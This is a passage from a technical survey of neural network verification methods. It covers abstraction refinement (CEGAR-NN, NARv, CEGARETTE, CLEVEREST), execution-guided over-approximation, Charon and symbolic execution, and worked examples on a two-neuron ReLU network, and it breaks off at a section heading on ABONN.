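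Elboher and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose sums are x1 − 2x2, 4x1 − x2 and 2x1 − 3x2. Merging all three gives 4x1 − x2. At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the neuron with value 1, 0 for the one with value 4, and 2 × 2 = 4 for the one with value 2, so CEGAR-NN splits off the neuron with value 1 and leaves the other two merged. If one split doesn't eliminate the counterexample, CEGAR-NN makes further splits.

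The tool can start by merging neurons until no two in a layer share a class, which leaves at most four neurons per layer. Alternatively, it can test N′ on sample inputs after each merge and stop when the property fails on one of them. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster on ACAS Xu, although Elboher and colleagues had expected the more cautious start to save refinements. The coarse networks needed more rounds of refinement, but each round was easy.

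### Results for CEGAR-NN

The main experiment in 2019 used 90 ACAS Xu queries to check whether the networks always advise "clear of conflict" for distant intruders. With a 20-hour limit, CEGAR-NN solved 58, while the verifier Marabou on its own solved 35. On queries that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds. The final abstract networks were easier to verify than the originals, even though they averaged 385 neurons compared with the original 310. They were larger because the copying step had first expanded the 300 hidden neurons to 1,200.

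On 900 robustness queries with a radius of 0.1, CEGAR-NN solved 805, while plain Marabou solved 893. But on the 805 queries that both solved, CEGAR-NN's median time was much lower, at 0.026 seconds compared with 15.07 seconds for Marabou.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, later used robustness queries from the same source and found that nearly all the properties were false. On a false property, CEGAR-NN can stop as soon as a counterexample from the coarse network is also a counterexample for the real one. The median time of 0.026 seconds therefore mostly reflects how quickly the tool finds counterexamples, and is weak evidence that small networks suffice for proofs.

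### NARv and the cost of copying

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, criticise CEGAR-NN for making the network four times larger before trying to shrink it. Their tool, NARv, splits neurons into copies based only on whether they raise or lower the output, which at most doubles the network. The copy that raises the output keeps its positive weights to neurons that also raise it and its negative weights to neurons that lower it. The other copy keeps the remaining weights.

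NARv can also freeze a neuron by replacing its value with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value if the neuron pushes the output up, and a lower bound if it pushes the output down. The verifier then adds the constant's effect to the biases of the next layer and deletes the neuron. On the two-neuron network, freezing the first ReLU at its upper bound of 2 gives 2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which never exceeds 4. This bound is still too loose to prove that y is below 2.5, but it is much tighter than the bound of 8 from merging.

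At each step, NARv selects the neuron with the lowest estimated value and either freezes or merges it, whichever it estimates will lose less accuracy. The order of these steps matters because merges in adjacent layers interact. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 1, and the other two weights are 0. Merging c and d first gives both a and b a weight of 1 into the merged neuron, and merging a and b then adds these to 2. Merging a and b first gives the pair a weight of 1 to each of c and d, and merging those leaves 1. Undoing these steps in the wrong order might not produce an over-approximation. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps in a graph and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

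Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of four radii, with a one-hour limit. All three tools used Marabou as the underlying verifier.

| Radius | Solved by NARv | Solved by CEGAR-NN, cautious start | Solved by CEGAR-NN, full merge | Mean times in the same order (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 50 / 629 / 1,373 |
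| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 88 / 1,185 / 1,980 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 105 / 2,331 / 2,836 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 169 / 2,742 / 3,035 |

The paper's main speedup figures come only from the first row, where NARv is 11.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN with a cautious start and 26.6 times faster than CEGAR-NN with the full merge. At that radius, however, CEGAR-NN with a cautious start solved four more queries than NARv. The larger radii are better evidence for NARv because CEGAR-NN often ran out of time there.

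The sizes of the final networks support the criticism about copying. NARv's averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, fewer than the original 300, whereas CEGAR-NN's averaged 684 to 887. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of copying, because NARv also introduced freezing and new rules for choosing each step.

NARv also improved on plain verifiers, but mainly on hard queries. On a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, it was slower than Marabou at a radius of 0.02, taking 100 seconds on average compared with 60. At 0.05, it solved 20 of 25 queries within ten hours, while Marabou solved 7. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, NARv solved 7 of the 12 queries at a radius of 0.003, and Marabou solved none. When Liu and colleagues used the verifier Planet instead of Marabou, both Planet and NARv solved every digit query, and NARv cut the mean time by 54% to 78%.

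### When every counterexample is spurious

A merged network can be so coarse that it violates the property everywhere. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with one input x between 20 and 21:

y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x).

The property to verify is that y is at most 800 for x between 20 and 21. It is true, since y equals 34x on this range and cannot exceed 714. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), whose output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every input is a spurious counterexample. Refinement then restores the original network, which the verifier would have done better to check without the abstraction.

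Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the property along with the network. The merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original network's is at most 714, so the gap between them is at least 686 at every input. The verifier can raise the threshold by this amount, from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, so it satisfies the new property, which means the original network satisfies the old one. Their tool, CEGARETTE, computes the gap by subtracting an upper bound on N from a lower bound on N′. If the result is not positive, it leaves the threshold unchanged.

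But checking N′ against a raised threshold cannot prove anything that the upper bound on N does not already prove. Let L be the lower bound on N′, U the upper bound on N, and c the original threshold. If N′ stays below the raised threshold c + L − U, then so does L, and therefore U ≤ c, which proves the property without N′. In the example, the upper bound of 714 is enough.

CEGARETTE finished 2,674 robustness queries across ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, against 1,618 for CEGAR-NN, though it finished fewer on a digit classifier with 15 hidden layers (529 against 595). On ACAS Xu alone, CEGARETTE finished 851 and CEGAR-NN finished 397. CEGARETTE also finished 397 when it used simple interval bounds instead of its usual tighter ones, so much of the gain may come from computing good bounds on the original network first. Raising the threshold can still help with false properties, because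 it rules out abstract counterexamples that exceed the old threshold only slightly, and it also changes the path of refinement.

Zhao and colleagues answer the objection with adversarial attacks. Coarse networks usually have many violations, and projected gradient descent, the attack that α,β-CROWN runs before branching, can find them much faster than a complete verifier. Their tool, CLEVEREST-NN, attacks the abstract network at the start of every pass. If the attack finds a spurious violation, the tool refines the network and attacks again. It calls the complete verifier only when an attack fails.

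It also uses attacks to decide how far to merge. After each merge, it attacks the new network, and if the attack succeeds, it undoes that merge and stops. The initial network may still violate the property, but not in a way the attack can easily find. This avoids the extreme case in which every input violates the property, since any attack would detect that at once.

On the 90 clear-of-conflict queries, with a three-hour limit, CLEVEREST-NN solved 62 and CEGAR-NN solved 41. On the queries that both solved, CLEVEREST-NN took 2,076 seconds on average and CEGAR-NN took 3,584. The comparison overstates the benefit of attacks, because CEGAR-NN gave erroneous results on 28 of the 90 queries, where Marabou reported that an abstract network satisfied the property when it did not. Some of the developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN confirmed the problem and attributed it to networks that contain both very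 large and very small weights. Merging can easily produce such networks because it adds outgoing weights. The soundness proof for the loop assumes exact arithmetic. All 90 properties are true, but a wrong result on an abstract network does not prove them.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the combinations in between:

| How the initial merging stops | Solved without attacks in the loop | Solved with attacks in the loop |
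|---|---|---|
| When no more merges are possible | 41, with errors on 28 | 61 |
| When an attack succeeds | 55 | 62 |

When an attack chose the starting abstraction, also using attacks in the refinement loop raised the number of queries solved from 55 to 62. When the loop already used attacks, choosing the start by attack added only one solved query, but queries solved both with and without this change were solved 2.17 times faster on average. An attack took 0.26 seconds on average, and a complete verification call took about 1,007 seconds. With both changes, CLEVEREST-NN called the verifier exactly once per query, the minimum for a true property.

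Attacks let the verifier reject bad abstractions with little computation, but they do not make a small network precise. If a property depends on most of the neurons, attacks only shorten the time the verifier takes to reach a network that is nearly as large as the original, or larger.

### Refining a sigmoid

The abstraction can also replace the activation functions and leave the network's structure unchanged. This is particularly useful for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Unlike a ReLU, it is curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes every piece linear.

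Wu and colleagues start by bounding each sigmoid with one straight line above and one below. When the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, at least one neuron has an input p and an output q such that the point (p, q) is not on the curve. For such a neuron, they add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at p. This is a lower bound if q is too low and an upper bound if q is too high. They prove that two segments are always enough to separate (p, q) from the curve.

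For example, if a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4, the straight line between the curve's endpoints, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982), is a valid lower bound. At an input of 2, this bound allows an output of 0.741, although the true value is 0.881. If a counterexample uses the point (2, 0.741), the refinement adds segments from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881) and from there to (4, 0.982). This excludes the point and reduces the largest gap between the bound and the curve from about 0.14 to 0.04.

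Each new bound has a kink, so the verifier may have to split on it as it would on a ReLU. Adding bounds everywhere could therefore create more work than it saves. Wu and colleagues add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. Every refinement keeps the model sound and eliminates the latest counterexample. However, the termination argument for merging does not apply here, because no finite set of line segments matches a sigmoid exactly.

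The main application involved specifications that include a second neural network. This network generates realistic changes to an image, such as added fog, and has one sigmoid for each pixel value in its output, which makes 784 for the digit images and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The verifier had to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for all changes up to a size δ. In one digit experiment, which distorted images by shearing, the verifier could prove an average δ of 0.104 with linear bounds and no search. Branch and bound with fixed sigmoid bounds raised this to 0.139, and CEGAR raised it to 0.157. CEGAR took 84 seconds on average and branch and bound took 8, each at the δ it could prove, so CEGAR was proving the stronger result. Across the ten pairs of networks, CEGAR needed between 0.6 and 4.5 rounds of refinement on average.

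Wu and colleagues also tested CEGAR's central claim by giving the verifier fine piecewise-linear bounds from the start, which was much slower than adding them on demand. The best starting limit on new bounds varied between datasets. On ten digit queries, starting with a limit of 10 and increasing it by half each round solved all ten, while starting with 50 solved seven. On ten CIFAR-10 queries, with the limit doubling each round, starting with 50 solved all ten and starting with 10 solved nine.

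CEGAR also helped when the initial bounds were better. PRIMA, a 2022 method that bounds groups of neurons jointly, proved robustness for 230 of 396 images on four sigmoid networks. Adding refinement raised this to 299. The largest gain was on a nine-layer network, where the number proved rose from 57 to 96 and the mean time rose from 136 to 324 seconds.

### Making set propagation exact where it matters

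A verifier that propagates star sets can keep the whole network and vary how it treats each ReLU neuron. It starts by over-approximating every undecided neuron with the triangle relaxation. When it finds a spurious counterexample, it runs the real network on the same input, looks for a neuron whose relaxed output differs from its real one, and treats that neuron exactly from then on.

On the two-neuron network with the property "y is below 2.5", the first pass gives a bound of 3 at (1, 0). Each neuron has a relaxed output of 1.5 there and a real output of 1, so the verifier can make either one exact. If it starts with neuron 1, the second pass splits the star in two, and one half still has a bound of 3, now at (1, 1). Neuron 1 is correct there, but neuron 2 has a relaxed output of 1 and a real output of 0. Making neuron 2 exact as well gives four stars in the third pass, all with bounds of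 at most 2.

The three passes analyse 1, 2 and 4 stars, seven in total. The branch-and-bound tree for the same property needed only five bound calls, because it kept the half it had already proved and split only the other. If the CEGAR verifier did the same, it would become ordinary branch and bound that uses the counterexample to choose the next neuron. A 2025 thesis applies CEGAR to star sets, and Demarchi and Guidotti report a null result for counterexample-guided refinement.

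A verifier can also refine from a whole region of spurious counterexamples. A 2021 method, spurious region guided refinement, takes all the points at which the relaxed network violates the property and recomputes the neuron bounds on that region only. In the example, the relaxed output can reach 2.5 only if x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5, so x1 must be at least 0.5 at any violation. Within this region, z1 and z2 both range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The triangle's upper line becomes 0.8(z + 0.5), and the two lines add up to 0.8(2x1 + 1), which is at most 2.4. No violation remains, so the verifier has proved the property without splitting, though it had to solve extra linear programs to find the new neuron ranges.

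A classifier has one such region for each rival class, and a verifier that treats them separately must repeat the refinement for each. ARENA, a verifier from 2023, removes several spurious regions at once. How much work this saves depends on where the regions lie. Linear programs need a convex region, and the union of two separate regions is not convex, so the verifier must use a larger convex set that contains both. If two rival classes both have their spurious regions at x1 ≥ 0.5, one refinement works for both. But if the second rival's score is ReLU(−z1) + ReLU(−z2), the mirror image of y, its spurious region lies at x1 ≤ −0.5. Any convex set containing both regions then lets z1 and z2 range over all of [−2, 2], so the bounds do not improve.

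### Developments since 2025

More recent work on Marabou also adds precision selectively, but it keeps the original network. For instance, the partial multi-neuron relaxation of Shmuel and Katz relies, like CEGAR, on the premise that most neurons do not need precise treatment, but it avoids the overhead of copying them first.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts because each verification run normally starts from nothing, a weakness CEGAR shares. Their rule does not carry over directly to merged networks, because each refinement produces a different network. However, splitting merged neurons can only lower the abstract output, so any box of inputs that the verifier has proved safe on the coarse network is also safe on the finer one. A conflict between neuron states is harder to transfer, since the neurons themselves change. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier method, residual reasoning,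 which speeds up CEGAR when the underlying verifier splits cases.

The experiments with merging all used Marabou or Planet, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test NARv with verifiers based on bound propagation. So the results do not show that a smaller network would help a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The evidence for sigmoids is somewhat broader, because Wu and colleagues also report proving more than α,β-CROWN did on the sigmoid benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition.

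## Generalising from concrete executions

CEGAR wastes work when its first abstraction is too coarse to exclude anything, as with the merged network that violated its property at every input. A verifier can instead start by running the real network on a single input, which requires no approximation, and then try to extend the result to a region around that input. Each success lets it try a larger region. In neural network verification, this strategy is called execution-guided over-approximation (EGO).

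### Where EGO comes from

The name EGO comes from a 2020 paper by Stanley Bak, who wrote the verifier nnenum. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a summary of nnenum that cites this paper. Neither the summary nor the tool's documentation specifies how EGO picks its run, which neurons it treats exactly, when it first tries an over-approximation, or what it does after a failure. The general idea is still easy to work through by hand on a small network, but the result is only an illustration, not Bak's algorithm.

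Bak's later work suggests a reason to be exact early. *nnenum* (2021), a paper on the tool's main optimisations, reports that applying abstraction refinement directly to neural networks slows verification, because over-approximation errors cascade from layer to layer.

Adding a third neuron, ReLU(y − 2.5), to the two-neuron network shows how this happens. This neuron is always inactive because y never exceeds 2. But the triangle relaxation only guarantees that y is at most 3, so the neuron's sum appears to reach as high as 0.5. The verifier then has to relax or split the neuron unnecessarily. If it first fixes neuron 1 as inactive, the bound on y falls to 2, and the verifier can tell that the third neuron is inactive too. In a deep network, one loose bound near the input can leave many later neurons undecided.

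*Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) describes the refinement rule in Bak's 2021 paper as replacing the first over-approximated computation with an exact one. Link's own verifier instead traces a spurious counterexample back to the computation that introduced it, which takes extra calls to the solver Z3. Bak's rule needs no such search and removes error before it can spread, but it can waste splits because an early undecided neuron may have no effect on the property. The 2021 paper describes nnenum as trying fast abstractions and splitting ReLUs when those abstractions fail, so the tool as a whole does not work purely from concrete to abstract.

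### Releasing neurons on the two-neuron network

The property is again "y is below 2.5", and the inputs range over the square where both are between −1 and 1. The diagonals of this square are the lines where z1 = 0 and z2 = 0. They divide it into four triangles of equal area, one for each combination of neuron states.

At the input (0, −0.5), z1 is −0.5 and z2 is 0.5, so neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active. The verifier can fix both states, which restricts the analysis to the bottom triangle, where the network is linear. It then releases neurons, replacing the constraint on each released neuron's state with the triangle relaxation. Each release enlarges the region and makes the analysis less precise.

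| Concrete run | States still fixed | Upper bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | 1 inactive, 2 active | 2 | proved on a quarter of the square |
| (0, −0.5) | 1 inactive | 2 | proved on half of the square |
| (0, −0.5) | 2 active | 3 | fails |
| (0, −0.5) | none | 3 | fails |
| (0.5, 0) | both active | 2 | proved on a quarter of the square |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 active | 3 | fails |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 active | 3 | fails |

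Starting from (0, −0.5), the verifier can release neuron 2 but not neuron 1. A verifier that tried neuron 1 first and stopped at the first failure would prove only a quarter of the square. Starting from (0.5, 0), it can't release either neuron. How far a run generalises therefore depends on the input the verifier picks and the order in which it releases neurons.

The two runs together prove three quarters of the square. The remaining quarter has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, and a third run, such as (0, 0.5), proves it. If the verifier releases neuron 2 first on the first run, the whole proof takes seven bound calls, compared with five for branch and bound from the root.

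α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, has a cutting-plane method called BICCOS that shortens the combinations of neuron states on which it has proved the property. This is the same operation as releasing neurons, but BICCOS starts from subproblems that branch and bound has already proved, not from a concrete run. Its results are evidence that generalising upwards can help on large networks, but they don't show that a concrete run is a good place to start.

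### Earlier work in program analysis

Software researchers had combined execution with abstraction well before this. In *Testing, Abstraction, Theorem Proving: Better Together!* (2006), Yorsh, Ball and Sagiv collect the states a program reaches in tests and use an abstraction to generalise them to a larger set. A theorem prover then checks that the larger set covers every possible execution and contains no error states.

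For example, a program might start with x = 0 and repeatedly add 2, and the property might be that x never equals 7. Tests reach 0, 2 and 4, which the abstraction might generalise to "x is even". The prover confirms that 0 is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that 7 is not even. If the program could also add 3, the prover would find a step that leaves the set of even numbers. The analysis would then have to add a new state to the set and check again.

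A verifier that generalises from runs of a neural network also needs a coverage check to turn a collection of tests into a proof. Because a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, the verifier only has to check that its proved regions include every allowed input, whereas a prover for a program with a loop has to reason about an arbitrary step because the program can run for an unlimited number of steps.

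*Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement via Program Execution* (Kroening, Groce and Clarke, 2004) presents a CEGAR method that derives inputs from an abstract model, runs the actual program on them and uses the results to guide refinement. It moves from abstract to concrete, the opposite direction to EGO. Running the program helped because complex data structures are hard to model faithfully. Neural networks have a much simpler structure, and one run takes very little time compared with a bound call. The CEGAR verifiers for neural networks also run the real network on each suspected counterexample, but mostly to check whether it is spurious.

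### A run that halves the linear programs

Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, uses a concrete run for a narrower purpose. nnenum's exact analysis passes a star set through the network and splits it at each neuron that is undecided on that star. The direct way to check whether a neuron is undecided is to solve two linear programs, one for its lower bound l and one for its upper bound u. Once Bak had dealt with unnecessary data copying, these linear programs took up most of the runtime.

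The verifier usually doesn't need the exact limits, only whether l is below zero and u is above it. If a concrete run gives the neuron a positive sum, u must be positive, so the verifier only has to check l. If the sum is negative, it only has to check u. At (0, −0.5) on the two-neuron network, z1 is negative and z2 is positive, so the verifier checks the upper limit of z1 and the lower limit of z2, solving two linear programs instead of four. Over 300 neurons, one pass would need at most 300 linear programs instead of 600.

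Bak then avoids many of the remaining linear programs with zonotopes. A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients each have their own range, with no constraints linking them, so simple arithmetic gives the limits of any weighted sum. If both limits of a neuron's sum are on the same side of zero, the verifier needs no linear program for that neuron. However, a zonotope cannot store the cuts that the verifier makes, so its limits become too loose as the search goes deeper. Bak therefore shrinks the coefficients' ranges after each cut. For example, the cut x1 + x2 ≤ −1 leaves neither input above 0, so both ranges shrink from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0], which reduces the zonotope's area to a quarter.

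These changes make each step faster but don't reduce the number of paths, because exact analysis still visits every feasible combination of neuron states. Bak ends the slides' account of the algorithm with the challenge of choosing between splitting a neuron and over-approximating it. Bak notes that neither is always best but gives no rule for choosing. The slides also don't mention EGO. Using a run to select a linear program is different from generalising from a run.

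### Letting samples decide where to stop splitting

Simulation-guided partitioning also starts from concrete runs, but it splits input ranges rather than neuron states. The method comes from work on neural-network controllers, and *TTT* (2024), a paper on reachability over discrete time steps, cites it. A controller's output affects how a physical system moves next, so the task is often to estimate the range of possible outputs, with no threshold given in advance.

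The method first runs the network on a sample of inputs and records the range of the outputs. It then bounds the output on each part of the input set with interval arithmetic. If the bounds for a part lie within the sampled range, the method leaves that part whole, because splitting it cannot improve the estimate when real runs have already reached both ends of the range. Otherwise, it splits the part in two and repeats the check on each piece, until the parts are smaller than a set tolerance.

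On the two-neuron network, suppose the samples include (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which give outputs of 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the whole square, so the method cuts x1 at 0. On the left half, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 1], so y lies in [0, 2] and the method stops cutting it. On the right half the interval is still [0, 4], so all later cuts go there, whereas a uniform grid would keep cutting both halves.

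The samples only guide the search. The final range comes from interval bounds that cover every part, so sampling doesn't weaken the guarantee. When a property gives a threshold, as in a robustness query, the verifier can compare each part's bounds with the threshold directly, and the sampled range is much less useful.

Samples can still reveal a violation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), NNV, a star-set verifier, first runs a simulation-guided search for counterexamples over a fixed number of samples. If the search finds none, NNV uses reachability analysis with repeated refinement, starting with either an over-approximation or the exact method, depending on the benchmark.

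Random sampling works well when violations fill a reasonable share of the input set. The false property "y is below 1.9" fails on about 2.6% of the square, so 100 uniform samples would find a violation about 93% of the time. But in high dimensions the share can be extremely small even if the violating region is wide. A box that spans 80% of the range of each of 784 pixels fills about one part in 10⁷⁶ of the input set. Gradient-based attacks do better because they move towards a violation.

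### Charon and the worst input found

*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) presents Charon, a verifier that uses such a search to guide its proofs as well as to find counterexamples. For a robustness query, the search looks for the input x* with the smallest margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. A negative margin means misclassification. Charon then proceeds as follows:

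```
verify(region):
    x* ← the input in region with the smallest margin found by optimisation
    if margin(x*) ≤ δ: return x*
    choose an abstract domain, using x*
    if the analysis in that domain proves the property on region:
        return TRUE
    cut region in two, using x*
    verify both parts
```

Charon learns from data how to choose the cut and the abstract domain, which is the type of over-approximation, such as intervals or zonotopes. Its optimisation may miss the true worst input, but this can't make a proof unsound, since Charon accepts a region only when the abstract analysis covers all of it.

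The two-neuron network shows why x* is informative. If the property is "y is below 5", the worst input has y = 2, which leaves a margin of 3. With a margin that large, intervals may well be enough, and their bound of 4 does prove the property. If the property is "y is below 2.5", the margin is only 0.5, and neither the interval bound of 4 nor the triangle bound of 3 proves it.

The location of x* also helps in choosing where to cut. Every input with x1 = 1 and x2 between −1 and 1 is equally bad, so suppose the optimiser returns (1, 0). Cutting x1 at the centre of the square, 0, gives a five-node proof, as before. Cutting halfway between the centre and x*, at 0.5, gives triangle bounds of 2.14 on the left and 2.4 on the right. Both are below 2.5, so the proof has only three nodes. The larger part can be easy because it lies away from the worst input, while the harder part gets tighter bounds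 because it is smaller. The example shows that a concrete input can improve a split, but it was chosen because its numbers work out well, so it is not evidence of the average gain.

The tolerance δ, a small positive number, handles cases where splitting the input would never finish, as with the property "y is at most 2". Charon would stop at once and return x*, even though the property is true, because the margin at x* is 0, which is below δ. The paper uses "δ-completeness" to mean that the verifier always reaches an answer, but a negative answer may refer to an input that only comes within δ of a violation.

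Combining attacks with proofs has become common since Charon appeared in 2019. α,β-CROWN runs projected gradient descent before it branches, and Bak's documentation for *nnenum* describes an optional search for adversarial examples with several attacks. These attacks look for violations, whereas in Charon a failed attack also influences the next domain and the next cut.

### One path at a time

Dynamic symbolic execution, a software testing technique, runs a program on a concrete input and records the condition at every branch. It then negates one condition, uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the new combination, and runs the program on that input. A ReLU network suits this technique because every neuron acts as a branch, and its condition is linear within each path.

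The run from (0, −0.5) records the conditions x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0. Reversing the second condition gives an input such as (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are inactive. Reversing the first condition of each of these two paths leads to the other two triangles. After four runs, the solver has no combinations left to try, and one linear program per triangle finds the largest y on it.

*NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) makes ordinary program-analysis tools available for such work. It extracts a trained network's structure and weights and translates them into Java, so that the symbolic execution tool Symbolic PathFinder can analyse the network.

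Separating the search for paths from the proof has two advantages. The proofs for different paths are small and independent, so a verifier can divide them among many machines. The set of feasible paths depends on the network and the input set but not on the property, so the verifier can reuse it to check other properties. On the two-neuron network, it can use the same four triangles to decide whether "y is below 2.5", "y is at most 2" and "y is below 1.9" hold, with at most four linear programs for each.

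The disadvantage of path decomposition is that the verifier must find every feasible path, even when one over-approximation could have covered several together. In the two-neuron example this means four regions instead of three, but the difference can be enormous in a network with hundreds of undecided neurons. Path decomposition therefore best suits a small network with many properties to check over the same inputs. It uses concrete runs but never generalises them beyond a single path, whereas EGO tries to.

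### Covering the whole input set

Each successful generalisation proves the property on one region, so a verifier may need a vast number of regions to cover the input set. Branch and bound also covers the input set with regions, the leaves of its tree, so a large number of regions is not in itself a reason to prefer starting from the root. The choice depends on how large the regions from concrete runs become and how much work it takes to enlarge them.

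A calculated example gives some idea of the second. Suppose a network has ten undecided neurons, all combinations of their states are feasible, and the verifier always splits on the neurons in the same order, giving a full binary tree of depth 10. Suppose also that the bounds first become tight enough at the same depth on every branch. A search from the root splits down to that depth. A search from concrete runs starts at a leaf, moves up one level at a time until a bound call fails, and then turns to the nearest part of the tree it has not covered. It treats a failed call on one subproblem as a failure on every larger subproblem containing it.

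| Depth at which proofs succeed | Bound calls from the root down | Bound calls from concrete runs up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,536 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 63 | 208 |
| 0 | 1 | 11 |

Working upwards takes fewer calls only in the first row, where almost nothing generalises. There, one failure just above the leaves rules out every ancestor, while the search from the root has to fail at each of them separately. This is consistent with the earlier argument that order cannot shorten a proof, which assumed that the verifier reaches each subproblem through a failed call on its parent. A search from concrete runs can skip those calls.

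The saving is also limited to just under half of all calls, even if every failed call is skipped. A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, and any proof that uses the same regions needs a successful call on each leaf. Larger savings would require better regions or faster calls. Calls near a concrete run may be faster, because most neurons are fixed and few need relaxing, so the table gives little information about runtime.

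The table also assumes that the verifier releases one neuron at a time, which would be a poor choice for a larger network. In the 2017 Reluplex proofs on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons, the deepest chain of splits averaged 47. Going from 300 fixed neurons down to 47 would take more than 250 successful calls for each region. A verifier with a fixed release order could instead use binary search, releasing half the neurons first and then a quarter more or fewer, which would take about nine calls. Even nine calls per region is substantial overhead if a search from the root can reuse its failed calls across thousands of regions.

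Coverage is easy to track when the regions come from a single tree, because the verifier can store each unexplored sibling in the frontier. It is harder to track when the runs are independent. In the two-neuron example, the run at (0, −0.5) proves the half of the square where neuron 1 is inactive. If the verifier generalises the run at (0, 0.5) as far as possible, it proves the half where neuron 2 is inactive. These halves overlap on the left triangle, so the verifier proves that quarter twice.

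The method must also find an input that no region covers yet. Random sampling finds large gaps quickly but small ones slowly, since a gap that fills one millionth of the input set takes a million samples on average. A solver can search for gaps directly. After the two proofs above, any uncovered input must make neurons 1 and 2 both active. Each proved region contributes one such condition, and these conditions are the same conflict clauses that SAT-based verifiers learn. Finding the next input to run is therefore a satisfiability problem with linear constraints, which is hard in the worst case.

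If every proved region is a box at most half as wide as the input set in each direction, covering the input set of a network with n inputs takes at least 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for 5 inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. Regions defined by neuron states can be much larger, because fixing one neuron's state may still let each individual input take its full range. For image inputs, this favours releasing neuron states over growing boxes around sampled inputs.

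Complete coverage is clearly feasible on ACAS Xu, as Reluplex's proofs showed in 2017. Bak reports that nnenum was the only tool to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2020 verification competition, taking less than 10 seconds on each. That result reflects all of nnenum's optimisations together, so it does not show how much EGO contributed. By 2022, nnenum was also running on larger image networks. Müller and colleagues report that it came fourth of eleven in that year's competition.

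NNV's 2025 version also offers a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a sample of runs to estimate a range for future outputs. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this method scales better to larger networks and inputs than the star-set methods but provides only probabilistic guarantees. It generalises from concrete executions without checking the inputs it did not sample, so it cannot prove a robustness query as defined here, which requires the classification to hold for every input.

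## Ordering subproblems by the likelihood of a counterexample

Depth-first and breadth-first search fix the order of visits in advance, whatever the bound calls return. On the invented depth-10 tree, each was fast or slow depending on where the violation lay. Fukuda and colleagues argue that no fixed order is right, because some subproblems are more likely than others to contain a violation, and the bound calls already give some evidence of which ones. A verifier should search the most likely subproblems first and stop at the first real counterexample.

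According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, a 2021 method treated each rival class as a separate subproblem and started with the classes most similar to the correct one. For a handwritten 4, it might check for confusion with 9 before 0. Three tools from 2025, ABONN (built by Fukuda and colleagues), Oliva and Olive, apply the same idea at a finer level, to individual nodes of the branch-and-bound tree. They come from overlapping groups of researchers and use nearly the same score, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

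### Counterexample potentiality

A bound call gives a value p, which is a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds on the subproblem. For the property "y is below t", p is t minus the upper bound on y. After each call, ABONN gives the node a score, its counterexample potentiality:

```
score = −∞                              if p > 0
score = +∞                              if p < 0 and the counterexample is real
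score = λ·depth/K + (1 − λ)·p/p_min     otherwise
```

Depth is the number of splits between the root and the node, K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fukuda and colleagues do not define p_min, but the paper on Olive defines it as the lowest bound in a search tree. If splits never loosen a bound, the root has the lowest bound, so p/p_min is the fraction of the root's shortfall that remains.

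The depth term raises the score of deeper nodes, where an apparent violation is more likely to be real, but only slightly on the networks in the experiments. With λ = 0.5, ten extra levels add about 0.01 to the score on a network of 512 neurons and 0.0007 on one of 6,756. On the larger networks, the score therefore orders subproblems almost as global optimisers do, with the worst bound first.

A negative bound p does not always indicate a violation, because p equals the true worst margin minus the relaxation error, and computing the bound does not show how much each contributes. On the two-neuron network with the property "y is below 2.5", fixing neuron 1 as active leaves p at −0.5, although the true margin there is 0.5 and the relaxation error is 1. A search that takes the lowest p first would go straight to this subproblem and find no counterexample.

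The Oliva paper justifies the score by assuming that the over-approximation of a smaller set always lies inside the over-approximation of a larger one. This assumption is reasonable, but it only compares a subproblem with the subproblems inside it. The search has to choose between siblings, neither of which contains the other, so how well p ranks them has to be tested empirically.

### Monte Carlo tree search in ABONN

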